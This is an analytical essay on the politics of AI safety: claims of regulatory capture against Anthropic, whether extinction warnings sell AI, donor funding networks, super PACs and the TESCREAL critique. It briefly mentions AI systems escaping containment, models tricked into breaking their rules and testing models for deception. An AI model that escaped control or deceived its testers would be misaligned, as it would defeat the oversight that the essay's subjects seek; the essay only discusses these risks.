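Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. He thinks Anthropic wrote the rest to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted it. That motive would explain the demanding court procedure even if Anthropic had no plan against competitors. The government could abuse a power to block models, and a company that has been in a fight with the government has reason to want a judge involved. But if advocates are right about what the bill would do, Anthropic still put its own legal protection ahead of the public's safety.

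Sacks and the advocates could both be right. A law could impose paperwork on start-ups and still fail to restrain the largest companies, which would be the worst outcome for everyone except those companies. But their complaints conflict over audits. If evaluators competed to sell quick, cheap audits, the audits would do little for safety, but they would also keep few start-ups out of the market.

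### Capture without intent

Most of the evidence about motives is ambiguous. Anthropic endorsed a law that exempts its small competitors and asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to shut rivals out. It also weakened SB 1047 and drafted a bill that would have made its models harder to block. A company that wanted light, predictable rules and one national standard would have done all of this, and so might one that sincerely feared both AI and the government. Without internal documents, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

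The nonprofit groups that sponsored SB 1047 and attacked Anthropic's draft often opposed the companies they supposedly served. Their sincerity doesn't rule out capture as an outcome, since Yandle's theory allows for Baptists who help bootleggers without meaning to. But it does mean that critics need to show how a particular law benefits the companies.

Laws can favor large companies even if nobody plans it. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that websites used, such as advertising and analytics firms. Websites soon used about 15% fewer suppliers, and the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated because sites were more likely to drop the small ones.

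AI safety laws could have a similar effect on companies just above the threshold. The ten-person compliance team from the earlier example would cost $5 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and less than 0.01% for Anthropic, which takes in $65 billion. Both shares are small, but the smaller company's is more than a hundred times larger. Legislators can reduce the difference by adding duties gradually as revenue rises, or by having the state pay for some of the testing.

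The cost of computing power probably matters more, and it favors the largest companies with or without regulation. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about 28 times as much as that compliance team does in a year. Repealing SB 53 would therefore save a challenger a few million dollars, but the challenger would still need well over $100 million for chips.

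## Whether the warnings sell AI or speed it up

Some critics think the warnings help AI companies raise the money they need for chips. Anyone who says AI could end humanity is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful, and powerful technology attracts investors, customers and ambitious researchers. Some critics accuse the companies of deliberately spreading fear as advertising. Others, including people inside the AI safety movement, accept that the fear is sincere but argue that it led advocates to help build the technology they feared.

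### The case that fear is advertising

Coxon's resignation prompted several articles calling the warnings a sales pitch. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology able to destroy everyone seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. Marx adds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about escaping AI agents bring press coverage and impress investors. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, describes the effect on customers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

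These critics disagree about how deliberate the pitch is. The journalist Kat Tenbarge, in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the industry imposed the extinction story on the public, but he writes in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that its leaders now seem to believe it. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them would therefore count against Tenbarge's version but not Ball's or Serazio's.

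In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall finds it bizarre that the industry calls its product essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate everyone. He also points out that effective altruists and people with related beliefs are common among both AI developers and those warning about AI. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a more political version of the criticism, in which Anthropic uses fear to sway legislators instead of investors.

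In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues, among other things, that a plot to sell AI through warnings would be "incredibly dumb", but he dismisses the idea too quickly. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that AI will become enormously profitable, and a 5% chance that governments would shut it down if it did. If a frightening interview raises her first estimate to 30%, the company still gains unless the interview also raises the second above about 37%, because 0.30 × 0.63 is roughly equal to 0.20 × 0.95.

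A company can imply that its AI is powerful by promising to cure cancer or automate offices, and unlike warnings of extinction, these promises give governments no reason to shut anything down. Jensen Huang sells a great many AI chips while describing the risks as overblown. The wish to advertise therefore doesn't explain why some companies bring up extinction, though it may explain why companies exaggerate what AI can do.

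### What company leaders said before they had companies

Alexander shows that Amodei expressed fear of AI before he worked at an AI company, which he would have had no reason to do if AI companies had invented the fear to sell their products. A transcript dated 27 October 2013 records him discussing strategy with Yudkowsky and others concerned about AI risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry.

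In July 2017 Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI. He worried that an arms race between developers would push safety aside, and he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 plan to pace the frontier resembles the one he supported nine years earlier, which by Hedley's account did nothing for the company's fundraising at the time.

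Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI ten months later, so his case is weaker evidence than Amodei's.

Ball's own examples also count against the idea that the industry imposed the story. He mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and neither man had AI to sell. The companies could still have made an existing fear much more widely known.

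Early warnings show that fear of AI is older than the AI companies, but someone who sincerely holds that fear can still learn to use it to sell AI. It would be suspicious if executives sounded more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported the opposite in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private.

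Outsiders can't check those conversations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030 as fantasy, but he argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon, who had spent about three years at the two companies, could probably say what many of his colleagues believed. Tenbarge had cited reports that Coxon spent only weeks or months at Anthropic, which is compatible with Marcus's figure because most of the three years were at OpenAI.

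### Whether people with no stake worry less

The best-known independent warnings come from Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is misleading about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years, though he quit so that he could speak freely. LeCun is the least worried of the three, and he now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern, but if warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect LeCun to give them.

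Some employees have also risked money to warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These cases are hard to explain as advertising, but they reveal little about how common the worry is, because colleagues who aren't alarmed have no reason to resign in public.

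Surveys are better for that. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled AI researchers since 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its 2024 round. According to Alexander, most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

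People who worry about AI might be more willing to answer such a survey. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how her team tried to prevent this, using the 2023 round as an example. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants $50. About 15% responded. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

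Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of AI smarter than humans, the median estimate of the risk was also 5%, the same as for the whole group. The result therefore did not come from enthusiasts for AI safety.

The researchers who didn't reply could still think differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. If every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, that share would be 6% to 8% of those contacted. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey alone can't establish that it is a majority of the field.

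Another survey makes researchers' worry about existential risk look less urgent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from mid-2024, more than three quarters of them from people at universities and research organizations. Each researcher was asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often. About 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

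O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a lower response rate than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analyzed came from about 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

The two surveys asked different questions, so both results can be accurate. A researcher may think extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as a concern, since it is already happening. But someone who seriously believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying would be unlikely to worry more about misinformation. Many of the probabilities in the AI Impacts survey are probably rough guesses that the respondents don't act on. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that survey partly because its questions treat researchers as if they could predict the future. Grace herself says the numbers are not reliable forecasts.

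Alexander is therefore wrong to say that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies, if he means people like Amodei. He is right that many researchers with nothing to sell see a real danger. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. Those firms include many that don't build frontier models, so the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular.

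Opinion may also have shifted since 2024. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development (reported in Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is a more direct test, because it was written for the investors whom the warnings supposedly attract. It refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its section on risks fills 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The same section in SpaceX's prospectus fills 38 of more than 250 pages.

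Much of the length of Anthropic's risk section comes from legal caution, since investors can sue a company that hides an important risk. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Mills counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, and nobody accuses it of using warnings of catastrophe as marketing.

The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 don't read like advertising either. Among the risks to its business, Anthropic warns that its models could improve too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic will sound like a normal company. If warnings about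 extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would have had reason to include more of them.

The founders' letter does make a milder pitch, saying that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and presenting Anthropic as a company founded to secure the benefits and avoid the dangers. Fear of AI could help a company with that reputation, because a bank that thinks AI is dangerous may pay more for a supplier it considers careful. This is a more believable commercial motive than the one most critics describe. But such fear would help Anthropic at the expense of less trusted rivals, so this motive can't explain why the heads of competing companies give the same warning.

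In paid advertising, by contrast, companies emphasize empowerment and efficiency, according to Serazio's study of more than 70 television commercials for AI. The commercials showed people using AI to organize book clubs, write fan letters and prepare eulogies. Serazio argues that companies must make an unpopular technology feel like an acceptable part of ordinary life. If he is right, their marketing departments are trying to reduce fear of AI.

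Sales figures don't show whether the warnings help sell AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's rapid growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but only the last three weeks of that quarter came after Coxon's posts. Seymour observes that the warnings haven't hurt business, but that doesn't show they helped.

Warnings about particular abilities are better advertising than warnings about extinction. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The announcement drew wide publicity, and OpenAI released the full model that November. When Anthropic says that Mythos is dangerously good at finding software flaws, it also tells security companies that the model might find flaws for them. A warning that a model might escape control doesn't appeal to customers in this way. Critics therefore have good reason to ask for evidence when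 a company calls its newest model too dangerous to release.

### How advocates helped to build the companies

There is stronger evidence that advocates sped up AI without meaning to. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium magazine, 2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that they "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". He traces links between the movement and three of the leading companies.

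DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, who donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met a DeepMind founder at one of the institute's events. Another important early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Fear of AI contributed more directly to the creation of OpenAI. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever attended a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and signed an open letter on AI safety. Within a year they were among OpenAI's founders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

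In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, citing concerns about alignment. Karnofsky was married to Daniela and had been Dario's roommate. Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud.

The movement also supplied staff to AI laboratories. According to Landau-Taylor, effective altruists began inviting the heads of these laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences in 2015. Leading advocates did not start criticizing the laboratories publicly until 2022, and some have since said they regret helping to launch them.

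Landau-Taylor says the danger was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists why they wanted to raise awareness of superintelligence when doing so might inspire people to build it. He says both thought this was plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but some insiders have reached the same conclusion. One participant in a discussion Akash started on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

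The survey by O’Donovan and colleagues offers some support for this account. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So if advocates convince people that AGI is coming, some may become eager rather than cautious. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are excited about a technology tend to believe it will arrive.

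### Whether the race would have happened anyway

The claim that the AI safety movement created the race is too strong. Google started a large deep-learning project in 2011, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meta hired LeCun to run a laboratory in 2013. These companies had commercial reasons to develop AI and would probably have competed over it eventually. Thiel and DeepMind's founders might also have met somewhere else. The movement's most important contribution was probably to OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022 and convinced other companies that language models could be a huge business.

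Advocates can also reply that someone was going to run these companies, and that it is better if that person takes the danger seriously. Without the movement, the heads of the leading laboratories might all be telling the public not to worry. Politicians paid attention in 2023 partly because people building AI signed the extinction statement.

The more time the movement took away from safety research, the more good those leaders would have to do. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about delay, that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Two more years would then remove 19% of it. If the movement brought superintelligence forward by two years, the cautious people it placed in the companies would have to cut the risk by that much just to make up for the lost time.

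They may struggle to do that while competing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The argument for existential risk starts with this feedback loop. On his reading, a company founded out of concern about that risk is now telling investors that it has to create the loop.

Landau-Taylor thinks advocates are about to repeat their mistake, this time with governments. If they persuade officials that AI will decide the future, he expects the US government to fund it for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. History partly supports him, but the government can also change course, as it did in 1969 when President Nixon ended a biological weapons program that had run since 1943. Since Landau-Taylor made this prediction, the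 Trump administration has not taken over the companies' research.

He also sees no benefit in delay, because American institutions are getting worse and may handle AI less competently in ten years than today. Many advocates reply that they want the time for technical research, which accumulates even when governments function badly. Government attention could also help safety more than it helps the race. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars making AI more capable, so public money would add proportionally little to that but could multiply the much smaller budget for safety.

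Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon. If he is right, the movement helped to create some very useful products and did little of the harm it fears. His criticism is serious only if the advocates are right about the danger, so it can't be a reason to dismiss their warnings.

### Safety research that makes better products

Safety research can also speed up AI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgments, because they wanted it to pursue goals that are hard to write down. People compare two of the system's attempts at a task and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first system to do what the second model rates highly. Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

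An essay in the technology magazine Reboot argues that alignment researchers who set out to prevent extinction have ended up "building a product that people will pay for". The overlap is hard to avoid, because customers also want AI that does what they mean. This research has also made models better at refusing dangerous requests. But companies would pay for much of it even if they weren't worried about extinction, so donors who fund it for safety reasons may achieve little beyond helping the companies.

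A 2024 study led by Richard Ren, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as a co-author, examined how often safety tests measure general capability instead of safety. For each of dozens of models, the researchers combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number for general capability, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. Then they checked how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with that number.

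Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A company can get a better safety score on such tests by training a larger model. The researchers called it "safetywashing" when developers present gains in general capability as progress on safety. But on other tests, more capable models did not reliably resist users who tried to trick them into breaking their rules, and they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

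Safety and capability scores may rise together because of larger training runs, so the study doesn't establish that safety research makes AI more capable. A safety test can also be useful even if more capable models do better on it. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer for a hospital to use. Donors and regulators can still use the study to decide where extra safety work is needed, by checking which problems shrink by themselves as models improve and spending their money on the problems that don't.

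### Whether worried researchers should leave

Some insiders think advocates stayed too friendly with AI companies for too long. The essay *What just happened?* criticizes a habit in the alignment community of using arguments about good consequences while "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments", and connects this to a broader reluctance to challenge powerful organizations, including AI companies. Another participant in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies themselves as the danger.

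On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". LawZero, the nonprofit AI laboratory he founded in 2025, could hire some of the people who take his advice. That is a reason to check his argument, but he had little to gain financially from making it.

The effect of leaving depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, so he was making AI more capable. When one such researcher quits, the company can often replace them, and the race slows only slightly. If hundreds quit together, even a rich company would have trouble replacing them, because few people have the experience.

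If a researcher who tests models for deception leaves an AI company, the company may release its next model with less scrutiny, and colleagues who worry less will make the decisions. She could do the same work from outside only if the company gave her access to its unreleased models. If Amodei keeps his promise to give outside evaluators that access, she would give up much less by leaving.

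## Whether money or ideology explains the concern

Some critics think donors' money explains the fear of AI better than any argument does. If a researcher quits an AI company and keeps working on safety, a handful of rich donors will probably pay her salary. Other critics blame a set of beliefs that many advocates already held when they first took an interest in AI. Neither explanation can settle whether AI is dangerous, but either could change how much to trust what an advocate says.

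### The fellows in Congress

The charge about money became national news on 13 October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

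The money reached the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year government posts. Horizon started with about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that each of the three senators Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, and that Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

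A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest. The New American, a conservative magazine, quoted him as saying that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

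Horizon's defenders point out that Congress badly needs the help. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes how lawmakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. The other people offering to explain AI mostly work for companies that sell it, so a senator without a subsidized expert doesn't get neutral advice instead. Two months after the first story, Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were also helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI.

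Open Philanthropy also funded two organizations with ties to White House AI policy. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in 2023, and RAND played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's AI order that October, according to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. It also gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) between 2019 and 2021. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's directors, then advised Biden on AI while Georgetown went on paying his salary. The government, not the foundation, funded that salary by reimbursing the university every month, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

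Politico was right that one foundation had bought its side an unusual amount of access, but that access produced less than the headlines implied. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks claims that a network of effective altruist billionaires, which he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", has used "propaganda money" to make Americans distrust AI. He relies on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict rules on AI or a halt to its development. She estimates that a few donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

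Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". The map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language but may not coordinate. Adelstein also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires pay to spread.

As proof that the money worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The same poll found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where these donors have spent far less. Rich Western countries were mostly pessimistic about AI regardless of how much the donors spent there, so the comparison with China provides almost no evidence about the spending's effect.

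But Weiss-Blatt's total now looks small. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. In the foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that program expects the 2026 figure to pass $1 billion. The foundation committed more in August than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research.

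The table compares these grants with what the AI industry and its opponents have raised for politics. The fundraising totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (both 2026). The donations come from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), and the lobbying figure comes from Lazzaro.

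| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | $168 million | 2024 |
| | $351 million | 2025 |
| | More than $1 billion (expected) | 2026 |
| Raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, which want light regulation | More than $140 million | Up to April 2026 |
| Raised by Public First Action, which wants stricter regulation | More than $80 million | Up to June 2026 |
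| Given by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked political groups | More than $180 million | Before the 2026 midterms |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Almost $69 million | 2022 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. They also cover different kinds of spending, since most of the foundation's named grants are for research, while the political groups buy advertisements. People can portray advocates as underdogs by comparing $1 billion with the hundreds of billions that companies spend on building AI, or as the establishment by comparing it with the lobbying budgets. Both comparisons are accurate, but advocates are no longer just a few worried academics with little money.

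Some of the funding figures in circulation are wrong. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for AI Safety was about $5.2 million, but The New American reported it as $5.2 billion, about five times what Weiss-Blatt says the whole network had spent.

### The super PACs and the Bores race

Both sides also tried to influence the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. One of these, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The group supports a single national rulebook that overrides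 state AI laws.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. One of the largest backers on the safety side of this fight is an AI company, Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, counts Anthropic's political giving, like OpenAI's, as part of the AI industry's influence operation.

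The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's combined total is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Leading the Future spent less and still defeated its target, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on AI.

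After that, both networks became more cautious. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a close race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI groups put into competitive races backed losers. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

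These results count against Sacks's claim. If $15 million spent openly promoting a candidate could not win one primary, it is harder to believe that research grants and fellowships turned a whole country against AI. It is still possible, because slow changes in what journalists and officials take for granted could matter more than advertisements in a single race.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI went further than accusing its critics of having hidden backers and used the courts to look for them. In 2025, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure, it sent Encode and six other nonprofits subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes him as writing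 that this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

Kwon had some reason to question Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. But OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, the California safety law, which had nothing to do with the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticized the subpoenas while he still worked there.

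Proof that Musk had paid all seven groups would not have made their objections to the restructuring wrong, but it would have shown that all seven objections came from one rival, which a judge or a reporter would want to know. Finding out forced small organizations to pay for lawyers, and the next nonprofit that considers criticizing OpenAI will take that into account. So a question about funding can be fair and still silence people, depending on who asks it and what powers they have.

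### Whether money changed anyone's conclusions

Fear of AI mostly came before the funding, which is evidence that money didn't produce it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue goals we didn't really intend. Effective altruism dates from 2009, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016, about three years after Amodei's recorded discussion with Yudkowsky.

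Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", unintentionally supplied another example. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) tried to expose Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to the movement before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's fear began before either company paid him, so his pay there does not explain it. Goertzel also says the fear seems heartfelt.

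His article does weaken Coxon's warning in another way. Many readers imagined an ordinary programmer who changed his mind after seeing something alarming at work. Coxon was already convinced when he arrived, so his warning is weaker evidence about what he saw there. But his report that his colleagues were frightened too doesn't depend on when he formed his own view.

The closest thing to evidence that money changed research comes from the neighboring field of biosecurity. Nancy Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Politico that her superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant, in 2016, and that it did not work on existential threats. Several other researchers criticized the foundation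 only anonymously because they feared losing funding, which suggests that its wealth discourages criticism even if nobody there asked for silence.

Connell's claim, if accurate, concerns which questions people study and how they describe them. Showing that grants change their conclusions would take more evidence. One could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and check whether the winners became more worried over the next few years. One could also look for grantees who published reassuring results and then lost their funding. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt have offered no such evidence. Open Philanthropy says it has funded people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

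Some of the money may even have made advocates more moderate. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has complained that effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because the campaigns could reduce their influence with AI companies. Funders whose purpose was to frighten the public would have supported her work first.

Donors can distort a debate without changing anyone's mind, however. Suppose 1,000 specialists could advise Congress on AI, and 100 of them fear extinction. A foundation pays for 40 of the worried ones to move to Washington, while only ten of the other 900 find a sponsor. Four out of five advisers now fear extinction, although only one specialist in ten does. A senator who takes the advisers as a sample of expert opinion will be badly misled, even though none of them is lying. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, described roughly this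 situation to Politico in 2023, saying that plenty of technical people disagreed but had no "funding or organizations to make a counter-position".

Hanson's complaint is out of date in one respect, because the industry now spends heavily to support the opposing view. The surveys discussed earlier are a much better guide to researchers' own views than a headcount in Washington, and they found considerable worry among people who had not been chosen by safety donors.

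### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the concern to ideology. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve the human body and mind, and extropianism was an optimistic, libertarian branch of transhumanism in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform civilization, and modern cosmists hope to spread through space and merge with machines. Longtermists think protecting people in the far future should be a top priority.

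Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and assumptions, and that they inherited much from 20th-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. In their account, hope and fear about superintelligence belong to one ideology, whose believers think AI will bring either paradise or extinction and so feel compelled to build it before anyone careless does. Torres, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the "doomers" and the people who expect paradise disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

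Much of this is convincing as a historical account. It fits the ties between advocates and AI companies that Landau-Taylor traced, and it explains why people who fear AI keep founding companies to build it, which the advertising theory can't explain.

The label also covers people who want opposite things. Goertzel is probably the best-known modern cosmist, and he wrote one of the fiercest attacks on Coxon. Andreessen shares the hope for limitless technological progress but counts the idea of existential risk among his enemies. If a theory covers both people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence and people who want to build it at full speed, it can't be used to predict which someone will support.

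An idea's origins are also a poor test of whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", helped invent the statistical methods that researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms, and those methods work. A person can accept or reject every step of the argument that AI poses an existential risk without caring about transhumanism or space colonies.

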